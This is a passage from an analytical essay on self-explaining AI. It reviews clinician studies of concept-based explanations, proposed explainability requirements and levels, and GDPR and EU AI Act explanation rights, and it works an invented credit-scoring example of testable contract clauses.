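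In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists slightly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Each diagnosed 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image per person. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers doubt this, because other studies have found that doctors rarely remember medical images.

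Chanda and colleagues suggest that the newer system helped more because it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, whereas the earlier one showed every sign it had found. The newer system was also more accurate, partly because separate parts of its last layer predict the diagnosis and the signs, whereas in the earlier system the signs determined the diagnosis. By the definition used here, the newer system therefore doesn't explain itself as the earlier one did, yet only the newer one significantly improved doctors' decisions. The two systems differ in too many ways to show that less faithful explanations are more useful, but the result is a reason not to treat better decisions as evidence of faithfulness.

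The doctors could not correct a concept in either study. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 dermatology professionals a slider for changing each concept. Seven used the sliders, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts but generally didn't improve the model's diagnoses. The seven were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who made no changes. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

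Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. The professionals agreed with the model's first diagnosis for 82% of the images where they changed nothing and 66% of those where they changed something. Since the model was right about 70% of the images, Furby and colleagues conclude that making changes helped the professionals trust it to the right degree. But the professionals may have used the sliders mainly when they already disagreed. Agreement also doesn't necessarily show trust, because two doctors can reach the same diagnosis without trusting each other.

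In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Those who saw its concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made significantly better moves than those who saw only the advice. Letting people also change the concepts did not significantly improve their moves further.

### Three outcomes, measured separately

The table shows how each study measured the three outcomes, if it did.

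| Study | Understanding | Trust | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogani and colleagues | No | Questionnaire | Accuracy |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Predicting the classifier's choice | No | No |
| Barua and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | No | Rating for each image | Accuracy |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | Accuracy |
| Furby and colleagues | Self-rating | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |

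None of these studies objectively tested both whether people understood a system and whether they decided better with it, so they can't show whether understanding is what improves decisions.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of these explanations highlighted parts of an image, and only six studies used concepts. Of the studies that explicitly measured each outcome, 76% reported better understanding, 73% more trust and 68% better decisions.

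The last figure probably overstates how much explanations help, because some studies compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. In one of the review's positive examples, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but it had already reached 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and the explanation added no significant improvement. Ud Din and colleagues also rate about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

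Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI. Two found that they do, and two found harmful effects. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

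## Can self-explanation be written as a requirement and tested?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can write "the system shall be explainable" into the contract, but that sentence would hardly help in a dispute. It doesn't specify who has to explain what to whom, and almost any output with a reason attached would satisfy it. A usable requirement states who must meet it, which cases it covers, and a test that the system can fail.

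For the phishing filter, an engineer might write: "Whenever the filter blocks an email, the supplier's software shall show the recipient how much each concept contributed to the score. If the recipient sets a concept to 0, the score shall change by the amount shown, to within 0.01." Anyone with access to the filter can test this in an afternoon, and a filter that displays concepts without using them would fail.

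### Nine requirements without thresholds

Leue and colleagues distilled nine general requirements for self-explainable systems from earlier lists. A system needs a way to produce explanations, and models of itself, its users and its surroundings to derive them from. Its explanations have to be understandable, with presentation and content suited to the audience, and it should be able to adjust their timing and scope. They also have to be correct and "good", where a good explanation is a correct one that measurably helps the audience understand. Leue and colleagues also add correctness and measurable help to their definition of an explanation, so a false account no longer counts as one.

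They check the list against two invented scenarios at a city junction. In one, a traffic management system notifies Alice, a passenger in a self-driving car, of roadworks and a faster route before she notices the problem. In the other, Bob is driving an emergency vehicle and asks how to cross the junction quickly and safely. The system sends him a route and live images so he can verify the route himself.

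Correctness is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Leue and colleagues want explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. Engineers may have such a model of a traffic controller they programmed themselves, but the only exact model of a neural network is the network itself, with all its unlabelled weights. Leue and colleagues also concede that models of the surroundings are simplified. Yet Bob's question is mostly about the surroundings, since he needs to know which vehicles are in his way.

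The list doesn't include any numbers either. "Measurably help" can be tested only once someone decides how much understanding must improve, in whom, and by what measure. Leue and colleagues offer the list as an abstract guide for future standards and don't claim it is complete.

### Levels of self-explainability

Beyer and colleagues propose a scale, modelled on the levels of autonomy for machines, that a buyer could refer to in a contract. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

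| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no explanation |
| 1 | Holds an explanation of its behaviour that people can access while it runs |
| 2 | Recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted |
| 3 | Tailors explanations to different audiences |
| 4 | Adapts explanations to the individual and elaborates on request |
| 5 | Explains all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience |

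The scale comes from a systematic review. A search of four digital libraries, as of April 2025, found 507 publications. Two researchers independently judged each by title, abstract and keywords, which left 154. Reading the full texts left 105. Only 56 of those defined explainability, even implicitly. Of the 24 that met the review's loose definition of self-explainability, 11 describe concepts that nobody has fully implemented. Eight of the others reach Level 1 and five reach Level 2. Levels 3 and 4 exist only as plans, and nobody has planned a Level 5 system in detail.

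These levels describe how a system communicates, so a system can reach a high level even if its explanations are false. MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but it would reach Level 1 at best because it explained itself only when a doctor asked. Beyer and colleagues also assign Level 1 to a system whose language model judges whether a web address is phishing and justifies its verdict in up to forty words. Like any chain of thought, that justification may omit the factors that determined the verdict.

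Assigning a level also takes some judgement. In the review's text, the MAB-EX framework is the only concept to reach Level 4, but in the summary table it is at Level 3 and a different concept is at Level 4.

Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations. Researchers pick measures that suit their project, most often effectiveness, accuracy and fidelity. Many prefer automated scores because studies with people are slow and expensive. None of the 24 self-explainability papers tested robustness, such as whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly.

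### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a company's fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and CK's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

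The judgment, as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, notes that people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The court considered handing over an algorithm insufficient, but suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

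A company can provide that kind of explanation for an opaque model by changing the input data and running the model again. The ruling therefore doesn't require a self-explaining system. But the words "actually applied" seem to mean that a post-hoc explanation must be faithful to the real calculation, not just plausible.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit. Under Article 13, providers (the companies that develop a system or have it developed) must design it to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, also requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output.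 The words "where applicable" suggest that a high-risk system may lawfully have no such capabilities.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* reproduces the reasoning behind this article, which is that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. A recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own. A guide for engineers, the aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explainability techniques in general as a way to help meet Article 13.

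Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, but not those used in critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

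| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide the information | The company responsible for the automated decision | The provider | The deployer |
| Who receives it | The person concerned | The deployer | The person affected |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | 2 August 2026 |
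| Must the explanation be built in? | No | Probably not | No |
| Would a post-hoc explanation do? | Yes, if it describes the procedure actually applied | Probably, if deployers can interpret the output | Probably, if it is clear and meaningful |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. According to the National Law Review, the article applies to credit assessment starting in 2027 and to medical devices starting in 2028.

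The Omnibus doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed rules, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus changes only the dates it specifically addresses. But Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. Systems already on the market by that date will generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change significantly.

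Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the article's practical effect, and someone like CK would probably rely on the GDPR.

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it conforms to official "harmonised" standards, which could set such thresholds. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard had appeared, on quality management. There is therefore no official test yet for whether a system is "sufficiently transparent".

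### Seven clauses for a credit check

It is possible to write stricter requirements. Suppose a lender buys a system that reads an applicant's bank statements, scores three concepts between 0 and 1, and calculates

score = 2 × regular income − 3 × missed payment − 1.5 × high debt + 0.5 + u

The lender approves applications with a score above 0. The term u comes from an unnamed channel that the supplier added to improve accuracy.

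One applicant has 0.9 for regular income, 0.8 for missed payment, 0.2 for high debt and a u of −0.6. The score is 1.8 − 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −1.0, so the lender refuses the application. The applicant explains that the "missed payment" was an incorrect bill that the sender later cancelled. An employee sets missed payment to 0, the score rises to 1.4, and the lender approves it.

The first three clauses in the table are tests of controllable concepts, and the other four are tests of traceable reasoning. The tests apply to every automatic refusal. The supplier must meet the first six clauses and the lender the last. All limits and results are invented.

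| Clause | Test | Fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts match their labels | Compare them with the judgements of trained reviewers on 1,000 applications | Agreement is below 95% in any group of applicants | Employees 97%, self-employed 88%: fail |
| Concepts carry no hidden information | Predict repayment from the system's concept values, then from the reviewers' | The system's values are more than 1 percentage point more accurate | 0.4 points: pass |
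| Corrections take effect and last | Correct 300 concepts, retrain the system and have the same people apply again | Any correction has no effect or disappears | None: pass |
| The explanation cites the records behind each concept | Delete the cited records and run the system again | The concept stays above 0.5 in more than 5% of cases | 3%: pass |
| The trace predicts the effect of a change | Change one concept in each of 1,000 applications | Any predicted score is off by more than 0.01 | None: pass |
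| The named concepts determine the decision | Set u to 0 in 1,000 applications | More than one decision changes | 42: fail |
| Applicants can use the explanation | Ask 200 people whether a given change would reverse a refusal | Fewer than 80% answer correctly | 84%: pass |

The system fails twice. It often misjudges "regular income" for self-employed people, perhaps because their clients pay them at irregular intervals. An average over all applicants could have hidden this error, since most of them are employees.

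The failure on u affects people such as a second applicant, who has 0.9 for regular income, 0 for missed payment and 0.2 for high debt. The named concepts and the constant add up to 2.0, but u is −2.3, which brings the total to −0.3, so the lender refuses. The explanation shows nothing the applicant could dispute, and the refusal would be as baffling as CK's, which came despite a good credit score.

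The supplier might respond by removing u and retraining the system. But if it trains the concepts and the decision together, information from u may leak into the concept scores. The system would then pass the test on u but might fail the test for hidden information, so the supplier has to repeat every test after each change.

The clause on records is necessary because a concept's name doesn't identify the data behind it. Someone who reads "missed payment" still needs to know which bill it refers to. Even a system that explains itself through named concepts could therefore fail to comply with the court's ruling.

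The numbers need as much care as the wording. Even if all 300 corrections work, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. The 95% limit for labels also makes sense only if the reviewers usually agree with each other. The researchers who labelled the emails for Bogani and colleagues' study often disagreed. A lender whose reviewers often disagree should define its concepts more precisely before blaming the supplier.

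A post-hoc explanation could pass some of these tests. A lender can rerun an opaque model with different data to find out which records mattered and what would have reversed a refusal. But an opaque model has no "missed payment" value for an employee to correct. If a regulator only wants applicants to get true reasons, the clauses on records, predictions and understanding may be enough. The other clauses are for regulators who also want people to be able to correct how a system interprets the data.

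### Should the law require such a design?

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons. Austria's social affairs ministry similarly writes in a manual for businesses that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court (Sozialministerium, 2025). These are strong arguments for a right to true explanations, but a faithful post-hoc explanation would satisfy that right too.

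The cancelled bill is a better argument for building explanations in. The system had misinterpreted an accurate bank statement, so correcting the data wouldn't have helped. The employee could fix the misinterpretation only because the system used a named concept. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly want developers to build mechanisms for human control into a system's architecture. In their medical example, a physician who disputes a diagnosis must be able to change it, and the system must then use the corrected result. However, they acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no generally accepted definition, which makes it hard to write into law.

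Cost is one objection. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850–€40,400 per system for complying with the rules on certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers far more than explanations, but excludes the cost of redesigning a system around concepts and labelling them. A small company with five such systems would pay about €119,000–€202,000 before any redesign.

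Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the existing demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus mostly buys time. The Parliament and the Council concede that the burden has been heavier than expected, partly because the standards are late. When it proposed the Omnibus, the European Commission warned that such delays could significantly raise costs and slow innovation. A new duty without a test would make this worse, since companies would have to guess what counts as compliance.

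A mandate could also make decisions less accurate. At the error rates De Santis and colleagues measured, their skin lesion model would make 66 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 cases than the original network, which is a large increase to accept for a better explanation. But the loss depends on the task. Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray models lost no accuracy, and Rudin argues that interpretable models usually do about as well on structured data such as credit records.

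Companies might also meet the requirement without helping anyone understand. A lender could send every applicant an accurate list of fifty concepts, or a supplier could choose lenient limits and easy test cases. Even a well-designed explanation can fail to improve decisions, as in the first melanoma study. An independent body should set the limits and choose the test cases, and the tests should include people who have to use the explanations.

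The case for requiring interpretable models is strongest for credit decisions based on structured records, where they are likely to be almost as accurate as opaque ones and a refused applicant has something specific to correct. For diagnosis from images, a regulator could instead require developers to build both kinds of model and publish their error rates, then allow the opaque one only if it is clearly better for patients.
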